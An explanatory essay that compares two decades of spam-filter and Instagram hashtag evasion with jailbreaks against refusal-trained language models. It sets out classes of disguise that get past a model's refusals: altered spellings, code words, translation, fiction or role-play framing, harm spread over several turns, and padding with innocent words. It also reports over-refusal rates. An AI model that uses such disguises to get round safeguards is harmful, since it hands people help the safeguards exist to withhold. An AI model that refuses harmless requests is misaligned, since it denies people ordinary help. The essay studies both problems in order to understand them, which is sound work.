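# What two decades of moderation evasion predict about refusal training in language models

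## Filters, refusal training, and how to tell a lexical refusal from a semantic one

Automated content moderation is the use of software to decide which messages a service will carry. Email providers use it against spam, social networks against abuse and banned topics, and some governments against political speech. People can try to get past a filter by writing the same thing differently, and for more than twenty years researchers have recorded how they do this and how the filters then changed. A similar problem now arises with large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Refusal training is the part of their development that teaches them to decline certain requests, and some users respond by rewording. A jailbreak is any input that makes a model give help its safeguards should withhold.

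How far the history of moderation evasion applies to refusal training depends on whether a model refuses a request because of its meaning or its wording. Researchers still dispute which it is, partly because most people who ask for something dangerous use dangerous-sounding words.

### Three routes to a "no"

A keyword filter blocks any message that contains a word or string from a human-written list. The rest of the message has no effect, so a nurse and a drug dealer who type the same listed drug name are both blocked.

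A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text, for instance into allowed and disallowed. People label thousands of messages, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights until it gives high scores to most of the disallowed messages and low scores to most of the others. The operator then picks a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it. Simple classifiers give each word its own weight, much like a keyword list in which some words count more than others. Classifiers built on neural networks also use word order and context. Both kinds learn whatever distinguishes the disallowed examples from the allowed ones, so if a single word does that well, the classifier will rely on that word.

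A refusal-trained language model refuses in the course of generating its reply, without a separate step that decides whether to refuse. It produces the reply a word or part of a word at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and a refusal is a reply that training has made likely for that kind of request. This makes refusals hard to count. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any reply in which the assistant says it cannot, will not or may not do what the user asked, even if the forbidden content follows. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores the content the reply provides, because what a model says about refusing often differs from what it does. By that measure, 16 recent models complied with 21% of 200 harmful prompts, 17% fully and 4% in part.

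### How refusal training works

A model fresh from its initial training on large amounts of text will continue a harmful request as readily as a harmless one. Developers then fine-tune it on example requests paired with the replies they want, mixing in harmful requests paired with refusals. The refusals can be a small share. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments by Bianchi and colleagues, gives about 5% of the examples as often enough to produce safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

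*Total loss* = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss measures how improbable the desired reply is under the current model, and training reduces it. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much refusing counts relative to answering.

A later stage of training uses comparisons or scores instead of example answers. *RISA* (2026) traces its history. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, people ranked alternative outputs, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards outputs with high predicted rank. Direct preference optimization drops the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Other developers derive the reward from written principles.

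OpenAI's more recent reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, also learn from written policies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how. A model first answers safety-related prompts with the policy text in the prompt. Fine-tuning then uses the same reasoning and answers with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to reason from the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning used to reward the model for refusing or complying correctly. Since GPT-5, the reward has been the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so an unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, and a curt refusal scores low. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that model was also trained to resist jailbreaks written by automated attackers, and half of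 the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker that supplied no training data.

Most of these methods learn from examples, and any feature of a request that predicts the right reply on those examples will lower the loss. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) models a prompt as the sum of a meaning signal and a surface-word signal. When harmful training requests carry both, nothing in training favors the meaning. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts when the refusals it trained on gave a stock apology followed by reasons, and 71% when they gave only the reasons. Removing the apology left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% on one benchmark and raised it from 2% to 6% on another.

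Xue and colleagues studied the other half of the example, the request. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request and keep the rest, so that a question about burgling a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a Llama-3 variant refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2 it refused 71%, and that figure fell to 45% as GPT-4o rewrote the requests further from the original wording. The last rewrite also dropped some of the content, so wording does not explain the whole fall. But a model that had learned to recognize only the harm would have refused almost none of the harmless requests even before they were rewritten.

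### Two tests and four cells

A refusal is lexical if the decision changes when a request is reworded but its meaning stays the same, and semantic if the decision changes when the meaning changes but the words stay the same. The rewording test checks for the first and the contrast test for the second. Both resemble earlier software tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which presents a method for testing language software, includes an invariance test, in which the output should stay the same after a change that doesn't affect the correct label, and a directional expectation test, in which the output should shift.

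Changing a sentence's meaning requires changing some of its words, so the contrast test keeps the alarming word and edits as little else as possible. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary and 200 harmful counterparts made by minimal edits. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a running program) with killing a person. Adding versions without the alarming word gives four cells, covering harmless and harmful prompts with and without that word.

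| Request | Keyword filter listing "kill" | Perfect judge of meaning | Refuses on either cue | Refuses only on both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming word (kill a person) | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, no alarming word (same aim, neutral vocabulary) | Answers | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Harmless, alarming word (kill a Python process) | Refuses | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
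| Harmless, no alarming word (stop a Python process) | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |

Four cells allow sixteen patterns of refusing and answering. Any system worth deploying refuses the top row and answers the bottom one, which leaves the four patterns in the table, and only the two middle rows distinguish them. A benchmark of any size that contains only blatantly harmful requests and ordinary ones therefore cannot tell a keyword filter from a perfect judge. A model that has learned something from both wording and meaning should show one of the mixed patterns. If it refuses on either cue, it is hard to evade by rewording but tiresome to use. Requiring both cues makes it pleasant to use but easy to evade.

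Real models refuse some fraction of requests, so each test measures the difference between two refusal rates. The word effect is the refusal rate with the alarming word minus the rate without it, with the meaning held constant. The meaning effect is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, with the wording held constant. A pure keyword filter has a word effect of 1 and a meaning effect of 0, while a model that refuses all harmful requests and no harmless ones has a word effect of 0 and a meaning effect of 1. "Lexical" and "semantic" are the two ends of a scale, and one model can fall at different points on it for different topics. Röttger and colleagues attributed the wrongful refusals they found in 2023 to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases.

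Developers now run tests of this kind themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported a rewording test in the system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. It rewrote harmful requests to be less explicit and added elaborate justifications to harmless ones, using 5,000 requests of each kind in each of 14 policy areas. Opus 4.6 gave a harmless response to 99.18% of the rewritten harmful requests and refused 0.04% of the harmless ones. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% of the harmless ones, apparently because it treated a detailed backstory as a sign of deceit. The prompts were synthetic and all in English.

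The rewording test is weak because "the same meaning" is ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues give two requests for identical technical information about setting off a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 model answered one and refused the other, which was phrased in a way slightly more suggestive of harm. That refusal was lexical if a request's meaning is only the information it seeks. But if meaning includes the asker's probable purpose, o3 was responding to some evidence of that purpose, though far too strongly. Yuan and colleagues take the case as a reason to judge what the answer would enable instead of judging intent from the prompt. The case also implies a stricter rule for rewording tests, that a rewording should reveal nothing new about why the person is asking.

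### Four classes of disguise

The catalogue of attacks on language models in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) has 79 entries for obfuscation and filter evasion and another 79 for deception, which includes role-play, hypothetical framing and attacks over several turns. Four classes of attack, sorted by what the evader changes, are enough for comparing filters.

People can disguise a word with altered spellings, look-alike symbols or encodings. A keyword filter misses the disguised word because the string no longer matches, and a classifier can miss it if its training examples lacked such spellings. A large language model's pretraining data includes a lot of mangled text, and the model can often recover the original word.

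Substituted words are euphemisms, emoji and code words. The social media term "algospeak" covers both these and altered spellings. A keyword filter misses substituted words until someone adds them to the list, and a classifier misses them until someone labels new examples. Unlike a filter, a language model has to understand the code for the user to get a useful answer. A model that knows the code well enough to give one also has the information it needs to refuse, while a private code will probably get a useless answer.

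Evaders can translate a request or present it as fiction, role-play or professional need. Translation defeats a word list or classifier built for one language. Framing often leaves the alarming words in place, so a crude keyword filter may catch these requests more reliably than a language model, whose training rewards going along with context. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that failures in several domains clustered in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. Translation into a major language seems to achieve less. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic measured harmless response rates between 99.11% and 99.87% in seven widely spoken languages, though the result may not extend to languages with fewer speakers.

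A system that judges one message at a time will miss harmful meaning spread over several messages, even if it judges each message perfectly, because no single message is harmful. The remedy is to judge the whole conversation. OpenAI tests for this with conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the intent.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official US taxonomy of attacks on AI, names two reasons why safety training fails. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt-injection attacks, lists the same two. In mismatched generalization, a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training never covered, such as odd spellings or a rare language. In competing objectives, training to be helpful and follow instructions conflicts with training to refuse, and framing exploits this conflict.

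### Why fewer errors of one kind usually mean more of the other

A false positive is a harmless message that a filter blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. In a language model, a false positive is an over-refusal. Scores for harmful and harmless messages overlap, so a threshold that catches more of the harmful ones also blocks more of the harmless ones. When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate filter can block more harmless messages than harmful ones. If one message in a thousand is harmful, a filter that catches 99% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will block 99 harmful and 999 harmless messages out of 100,000.

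Refusal training has no visible threshold, but it shows the same trade-off between catching harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 with and without the standing instructions that its consumer product adds. With the instructions, the share of harmful requests that received a harmless response rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, and the share of harmless requests refused rose from 0.09% to 0.47%. Both rates rose for all four models tested in both settings. The instructions were not the only difference for Opus 5, which always reasons before answering in the consumer product.

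A model can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones only if it separates the two better, and that depends heavily on the training examples. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained on disguised harmful requests alone can learn to treat the disguise itself as a reason to refuse. Ordinary refusal training raised one Qwen model's refusals of altered harmful requests from 22% to 36%, and its over-refusal on difficult harmless prompts from 26% to 79%. When Wu and colleagues put harmless requests into the same disguises and trained for consistent decisions, the figures were 47% and 17%. On a Llama model, however, the same method raised over-refusal from 31% to 39%. Xue and colleagues also got a mixed result when they trained on answers to their harmless leftovers. Refusals of school mathematics problems fell to 1%, compared with 96%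 after training with generic harmless examples, but the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8%. They counted refusals with a keyword search for stock phrases, so small differences in their figures mean little.

Theory suggests that a model trained to recognise harmful requests however they are disguised can start to overlook the details that make a request innocent. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) distinguished two faults in a classifier: reacting to changes that don't affect meaning and ignoring changes that do. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) analysed how reducing one fault can worsen the other, and argued that more varied training data may help with both.

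### From platforms to models

The platform evidence probably applies to language models too, because classifiers and refusal-trained models both learn from finite sets of examples, people probe both by rewording, and companies revise both without notice. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to reproduce encyclopedia text on 421 social topics. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% and changed on some subjects without announcement. In August 2025, for example, GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel.

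Platform moderation and refusal training also differ greatly. A platform can send a doubtful post to a human moderator or delete it a day later, but Dai and colleagues note that no person reviews a model's answer as it is generated. A disguised message on a platform must also get past an automated filter and still make sense to people, who usually understand language better than the filter does. With a language model, the same system interprets the request and refuses it. If evasion worked on platforms because filters understood language less well than people did, it should work less well on models as they improve. But if it worked because any judge trained on examples leaves gaps that persistent people find, better comprehension will not be enough to stop it.

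## Spam filters and the spammers who adapted to them

Email spam is the oldest of these contests and the best recorded. Researchers have archives of spam going back to 1998 and copies of the filters used against it, so they can check whether a trick disappeared once filters began to catch it. Email remained usable even though the early filters could not analyze the meaning of messages.

### From word lists to word counts

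The first spam filters relied largely on keywords. According to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003), the filters' makers assumed that words like "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" appeared only in spam. Legitimate mail also contained these words, and spammers soon switched to spellings such as "V1agra" and "un$ubscribe", which people could still read.

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) described spending about six months on rules of this kind. Simple rules worked surprisingly well at first. Blocking every message that contained the word "click" would have caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection, along with 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time Graham tightened the rules, they blocked more legitimate messages.

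Graham then stopped writing rules and counted words. He took about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones and calculated, for each word, the probability that a message containing it was spam. The counts revealed evidence he would not have thought of. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term, while "though" and "tonight" were signs of legitimate mail. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked nothing legitimate. Others had proposed statistical filters in 1998, as *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) acknowledges, but the 2002 essay made them popular.

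Filters that counted words also caught many misspellings. A respelled word is stronger evidence of spam than the original, because hardly anyone writes it that way except to get past a filter. Once a few messages with the new spelling are in the spam collection, the filter gives it a high spam score without anyone writing a rule for it.

### Naive Bayes and the padding attack

Graham's filter is a version of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces together:

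*Odds that a message is spam* = (odds before reading it) × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

The ratio for a word is its frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. They don't ("special" often comes with "offer"), but the filter works well anyway.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1:1. A message contains three words that favor spam at 99:1, 19:1 and 9:1, which raises the odds to 99 × 19 × 9, or about 16,900:1. The spammer then adds words that are nine times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, each of which divides the odds by nine. The first four words lower the odds to 1,881:1, 209:1, 23:1 and 2.6:1. The fifth lowers them to about 1:3.5, so a filter that blocks any message more likely to be spam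 than not will deliver this one. Graham blocked only messages with a spam probability above 90%, or odds of 9:1, so four words would be enough to get past his filter.

The message still contains the three incriminating words, so a keyword filter would have blocked it. Naive Bayes lets it through because it counts innocent words as evidence that a message is legitimate. For the same reason, it can deliver a friend's email that contains one bad word. Padding spam with innocent words works much like framing a request to a language model.

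One spam got past Graham's filter this way by accident. It mentioned Perl, Python and other programming terms, along with the name of one of his friends. Graham found this reassuring because those words would have been neutral in most other people's mail. He wanted each user to have a filter trained on their own mail, so that a spammer who learned to beat one filter would know little about how to beat the next.

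### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, calculated how many words spammers would have to add to their messages to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights to separate the two classes as well as possible. Both filters served all users, because few people had labelled enough messages to train a filter of their own. Lowd and Meek set each filter to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to mislabelled messages.

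| How the spammer chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy | Trial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Never works | Never works | None |
| Common English words (best source) | 898 | 845 | None |
| Words common in English but rare in spam (best source) | 112 | 149 | None |
| First good words found by trial | 59 | 20 | 3,083 and 4,262 |
| Best words found by trial | 29 | 9 | 61,982 and 68,987 |

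Adding random words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them. The large improvement came from the feedback in the adaptive test, shown in the last two rows. The spammer finds a message that the filter only just blocks, adds one word at a time, and notes which words get it delivered. This took some 60,000 trial messages. Lowd and Meek thought even 100,000 would be reasonable for getting 10 million spams past a filter, but 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

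In ordinary use, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spams than naive Bayes, but nine well-chosen words were enough to get spam past it. The filter puts heavy weight on the most informative words, so if a spammer finds those words, each one helps more. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how well it will stop someone trying to evade it.

Frequent retraining was the only effective defense Lowd and Meek found. They padded the spam in a set of 5,000 messages, added the set to the training data with extra weight, and tested the new filters on other padded spam. Before retraining, padding with words found by trial had cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining, both filters blocked as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, to within 1.5%.

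That is a striking recovery, but the padding in the test came from the same word lists as the padding in the training data, and the spammer had no chance to adapt after the filter was retrained. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that an operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words, but their experiment doesn't test this. Retraining on an opponent's messages is also risky. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) discusses an experiment in which training on padded spam led a filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail.

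### A game that never settles

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had already treated the contest as a game. The filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, above all from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer gains when a spam gets through but pays for every change made to it. A spammer who behaves optimally looks for the cheapest set of changes that gets message *x* past the filter in some altered form *x′*, and makes them only if

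*cost of changing x into x′* < *gain from getting it delivered*

The cost of altering a message includes lost sales, so a spammer will not change it so much that it no longer helps sell the product. In the experiments, a delivered spam was worth 20 units and each added word cost 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for this behavior. When a message looks innocent, the filter computes which spams an optimal spammer would have turned into exactly that message and adds their probabilities to the chance that the message is spam. On a set of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, plain naive Bayes missed 94 spams before tampering and all 481 after padding. The new filter missed 93 of the padded spams and blocked no legitimate mail.

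It did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spams while naive Bayes missed 408. The synonym test also represented messages differently, so synonyms alone may not explain the gap between 93 and 164. Still, synonyms are plausibly harder to deal with, because they remove evidence, while padding leaves the original evidence in place and adds something suspicious.

These results depend on the generous assumptions that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plays optimally without realizing that the filter has changed. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take repeated turns, the game never reached a stable point. Spammers used the words that the filter counted as the strongest evidence of legitimate mail, and the filter then gave those words less weight. When spammers dropped them, their weight rose again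 and the cycle repeated. The filter designed to account for tampering did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its performance kept alternating between two levels.

### Which tricks died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb looked for such patterns in real spam in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006). They used SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of rules, each of which adds points to a message's score if it detects a particular trick. The filter blocks messages whose total passes a threshold. They ran the rules over several years of archived spam, an average of 38,889 messages a month, and plotted how common each trick was over time. *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), a replication by Irwin and Friedman, gives their counts. Of 495 tricks, 48% fell to zero or nearly zero, which Pu and Webb called extinction. 13% persisted even though the filter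 could detect them, and 39% showed mixed or erratic patterns.

In Irwin and Friedman's own collection of 169,274 spams, 51% of the tricks went extinct, 31% persisted and 18% were mixed. The agreement with Pu and Webb on extinction is weaker support than it looks, because the two studies used different criteria. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which also count a trick as extinct if it was hardly ever present.

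Spam techniques could go extinct for reasons other than filters, such as a change in the software that spammers use. Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) checked the timing in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* by running six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spams collected between 1998 and 2010. In general, the rules new to a release matched less and less spam after it came out, as one would expect if spammers were reacting to it. One of Pu and Webb's examples of extinction was the use of formatting code to break up a word so that it looked normal on screen but a filter wouldn't recognize it. This trick spread in 2003 and began a slow decline at the end of that year. SpamAssassin didn't add rules against it until 2004, so if filters caused the decline, other filters must have acted against the trick before SpamAssassin did.

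Other tricks became more common after SpamAssassin could detect them. Illegal characters in the subject line went from about 1% of spam to 5%, and declined only after 2008. Pu and Webb suggested that some condition in the environment kept this trick in use, but did not determine which. The scoring may partly explain it, because a detected trick only adds points, and a message still gets through if its total stays under the threshold. Five of the ten persistent tricks that Calais Guerra and colleagues list involve the greeting that the sending computer transmits when it connects, not the wording of the message. The greeting is probably harder to change than text for someone who sends mail through hijacked machines.

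Spammers also varied widely. In 2010 the newest filter release was the best detector for only about 60% of spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Some senders still used outdated tricks, either because they had old software or because they believed the tricks worked. Calais Guerra and colleagues sorted all the messages in the archive into four groups by which releases caught them. The largest group, with 41% of the messages, was obvious spam that every release caught more often than not. Another group, with 11%, was difficult for all six releases to detect. They also saw signs that a type of spam common in 2006 was returning in 2010, after a newer release had become worse at detecting it. This resembles the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation.

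Some spammers put their messages in images, which text filters could not read. The security company Kaspersky called this a distinguishing feature of spam in 2006, when spam typically made up 70% to 80% of email on the Russian internet.

### Reading altered characters

Spammers kept misspelling words long after the early filter makers wrote rules against it. Writing about Gmail's spam filter, Google (2023) still listed look-alike symbols and invisible characters among the main ways of evading text classifiers. These tricks exploit the step before classification, in which the system turns text into numbers. Many systems look up each word, or piece of a word, in a fixed vocabulary, so swapping one character can turn a known word into an unknown one.

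RETVec, Google's replacement for this step, encodes the characters of a word directly, in any language, without using a vocabulary. A small neural network then compresses the result into 256 numbers. The network trains on words and damaged copies of them, and learns to give each word and its copies similar numbers, so the classifier that follows gets nearly the same input for "V1agra" as for "Viagra". *RETVec* (2023) reports that in tests the system was 10% to 15% more resilient to typos and deliberate alterations than common alternatives.

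Google reported that the change raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% over the previous version, lowered false positives by 19.4% and cut the classifier's use of specialized processors by 83%. The announcement doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how much more spam the filter now catches. But it missed less spam and also flagged less ordinary mail by mistake, so it had become better at telling the two apart.

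RETVec deals only with spelling, so it doesn't counter padding words or synonyms, which are spelled correctly. Its designers also couldn't easily build it into chatbots, because the 256 numbers it uses to represent a word don't convert directly into a choice of the next word. Their attempts to get around this were inconclusive.

### Spam written by language models

Lowd and Meek foresaw in 2005 that a spammer could hide a list of good words by having a language model turn it into sentences. Spammers now have much better language models than those available then. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study of unsolicited and malicious email sent from February 2022 to April 2025, which the security company conducted with researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The researchers trained detectors by assuming that people had written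 the messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to the project's page at Columbia University, by April 2025 language models wrote at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain money.

The senders used the models to polish their English and to produce many versions of the same message. Both used to take much more work. Spammers could not rewrite millions of messages by hand, and unvaried copies were easy to catch by matching them against each other. The study does not establish whether the new messages reach more inboxes. Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote it, saw no cause for worry as long as such spam remained text (Shein, 2025, *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*).

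Padding a message with extra words can defeat even a spam filter built on a language model, which takes word order and context into account. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters based on GPT-2 and BERT, two small models from 2018 and 2019. Both were about 99% accurate on a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers then found 11 words that worked as padding. In the worst cases, when the padding came at the start of the message, the filters caught no spam. The effect weakened when the padding came later. Current models are much larger, so the result may not hold for them.

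Language models may also weaken one of the older limits on evasion. Graham expected filters to force spammers into bland notes such as "thought you should check out the following", which few people would answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at a security conference in 2026, tested personalized messages on 7,700 participants. The researchers used each person's email address to search the web for personal details, and had a model write a message around them. These messages drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. The gain therefore came more from the personal details than from fluent writing, and the details cost very little to add. A message can now be persuasive without the vocabulary that used to identify it as spam.

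### Why email stayed usable

Lowd and Meek concluded that no spam filter is safe from attack, and nothing since has proved them wrong. Email survived mainly because filters don't have to stop every spam message. A missed one wastes about a second of the recipient's time, so operators could regularly let some through and concentrate on not losing legitimate mail.

Spammers have to send many messages because few people respond. Graham put the response rate at 15 per million at best. If a filter lets through 5 messages in 1,000, and people answer those at the same rate, the spammer gets one response for every 13 million messages sent. Better evasion brings more responses, but the disguised message still has to persuade a stranger, and many of the changes that help it get past the filter make it less persuasive. These constraints do very little to protect a language model, because someone who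 wants dangerous instructions needs them only once and has to persuade only the model.

Email filters also received constant corrections from users. When spam got through, the recipient could recognize and report it, which produced a new training example within hours of a new trick. The user of a jailbroken model has no reason to report the failure, so the developer has to find it some other way.

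Operators eventually stopped relying on text alone. Nick Feamster of Georgia Tech argued in 2006 that content filters were "fighting a losing battle" because spammers could change their wording more easily than anyone could build a filter. He proposed filtering mail by how it travelled across the network, which is harder for a spammer to alter. Sender reputation became a large part of spam filtering.

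## Instagram's ban on eating-disorder hashtags

Unlike spammers, who write to strangers who don't want their messages, people who evade moderation on social networks often write for readers who are looking for their posts, so writers and readers can learn the same disguises. One of the best-studied cases involves posts that promote eating disorders as a way of life instead of an illness. In 2012 Instagram tried to make these posts hard to find by blocking hashtags, the labels users add to posts so others can search for them.

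### What Instagram blocked

Gerrard (2018), in *Beyond the hashtag*, traces the policy to press coverage. In February 2012 a widely read article exposed eating-disorder blogs on Tumblr, and other outlets then criticized Instagram and Pinterest. By May all three companies had announced measures. Instagram stopped showing results for some tags and put a warning with links to help in front of others. According to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), people could still post the banned tags, but searches no longer found them. The ban was therefore a keyword filter applied to searches rather than posts.

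Instagram later also used partial restrictions, such as showing only 36 popular posts for a tag. It never published a full list of the tags it restricted, and the list changed from day to day.

Tags were a convenient target for moderation because pictures were hard to classify. When the photo site Flickr introduced automatic labels in 2015, its software tagged images of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". Human moderators had only seconds to judge a post. They could use tags to see what a picture was about, but only as long as users chose to add them.

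### Hundreds of new spellings

In 2016, Stevie Chancellor, Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues at Georgia Tech published the main study of the ban. They examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, a period that began before the ban. They started with 17 tags that Instagram had blocked or put behind a warning, and looked for lexical variants, which are altered spellings that keep the original meaning.

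Users had almost stopped using the banned tags and were using variants instead. The researchers found an average of 40 variants for each of the 17 tags, about 680 in all, and 107 for one tag. The variants also became more complex over time. A filter can catch misspellings by blocking every tag within one or two letters of a listed one, but the more changes it allows, the more unrelated words it blocks, such as "duet", which is one letter away from "diet".

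Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

De Choudhury suggested that Instagram's own search function contributed to the extra activity. Before the ban, a search for a tag found only that tag. Afterwards, it found dozens of similar tags that Instagram had not blocked, so users had more to look at and respond to.

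### Did the ban make the content worse?

Georgia Tech claimed in the headline of its announcement that banning words "makes it worse". The study can't establish this because it is observational and can't show what the same people would have posted if Instagram had left the tags alone.

The ban may have changed who was posting rather than what they posted. Suppose 1,000 people each publish one post under a tag. A hundred are committed members of the community, and 30% of their posts mention self-harm. The other 900 are less involved, and 5% of their posts do. In total, 75 posts, or 7.5%, mention self-harm. The platform then blocks the tag, and all the committed members move to a new spelling, but only 100 of the others follow. Now 35 of 200 posts mention self-harm, or 17.5%. The share has more than doubled, although nobody has changed what they write and the number of such posts has fallen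 by more than half. Likes and comments per post could rise for the same reason, since committed members probably respond to one another more.

Time is another possible explanation. A 2025 review, *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, cites a separate study by Chancellor and colleagues in which people who posted such content on Instagram showed more severe mental illness over time. The new spellings appeared later than the originals, so posts using them might have been worse even without a ban. Instagram was also growing quickly in these years, which would tend to raise likes and comments.

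Coded words are associated with worse content elsewhere too. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in 2024 that people were six times more likely to find harmful content about self-injury when they searched the web with cryptic terms. Perhaps the people who use such terms are more deeply involved, or perhaps search engines filter the plain terms better.

A stronger test would follow the same people before and after a ban. *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) did this for users of two hateful forums that Reddit closed in 2015. Many of them left Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and hate speech did not rise significantly in the forums they moved to. However, Reddit had closed entire forums, while Instagram had only hidden some hashtags, so Instagram's users had much less to rebuild.

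The Instagram study shows that the ban failed to break up the community and that posts under the new spellings were more harmful on average. It is unknown whether the total amount of harmful content rose or fell.

### What the researchers would have done instead

Chancellor suggested letting people search for the tags but showing them links to organizations that could help. Instagram could also change its search suggestions so that someone who typed one of these terms would see recovery terms instead of similar tags. Chancellor advised platforms to try to detect new variants before they spread.

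In 2026, fourteen years after the ban, researchers at New York University and Northeastern University audited child safety features on four platforms, as Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. When a test account registered to a child began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram's search bar, the app suggested deliberate misspellings that could get around its own restrictions. The researchers judged that 51 of the 86 safety features they tested had failed. Many relied on lists of blocked terms that a simple misspelling could defeat, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. The audit did rate YouTube's search restrictions a success. Meta, which owns Instagram, called the report "fundamentally flawed".

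Broderick (2026), in *Parents can now get Meta alerts about teens’ suicide, self-harm searches*, reports that Meta now alerts parents who use its supervision tools if their child repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. Meta has to recognize a term to send an alert, so a spelling it doesn't know would presumably not trigger one.

### Signals without tags

Gerrard thought that researchers and platforms both paid too much attention to tags. To find posts without them, she opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and looked for people by other means. Instagram restricted searches for tags but not other kinds of search, and through those she found 96 relevant accounts, 74 of them public. Of the 1,612 posts she coded from the public accounts, only 561 had a hashtag. On Tumblr, 218 out of 1,000 did. Across both platforms, 70% of the posts had no tag for a filter to block.

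These users recognized one another by details in their profiles and by the style of their pictures. Some profiles also had a disclaimer saying the account did not promote anything, which Gerrard interpreted as a message to moderators. She took a long time to learn the signals and accepted that she might misread them. Many were ambiguous, and some of the profile details also appeared on ordinary fitness accounts. The rules prohibited posts that "promoted" eating disorders, but even a moderator who understood every word of a post might not be able to tell whether it did.

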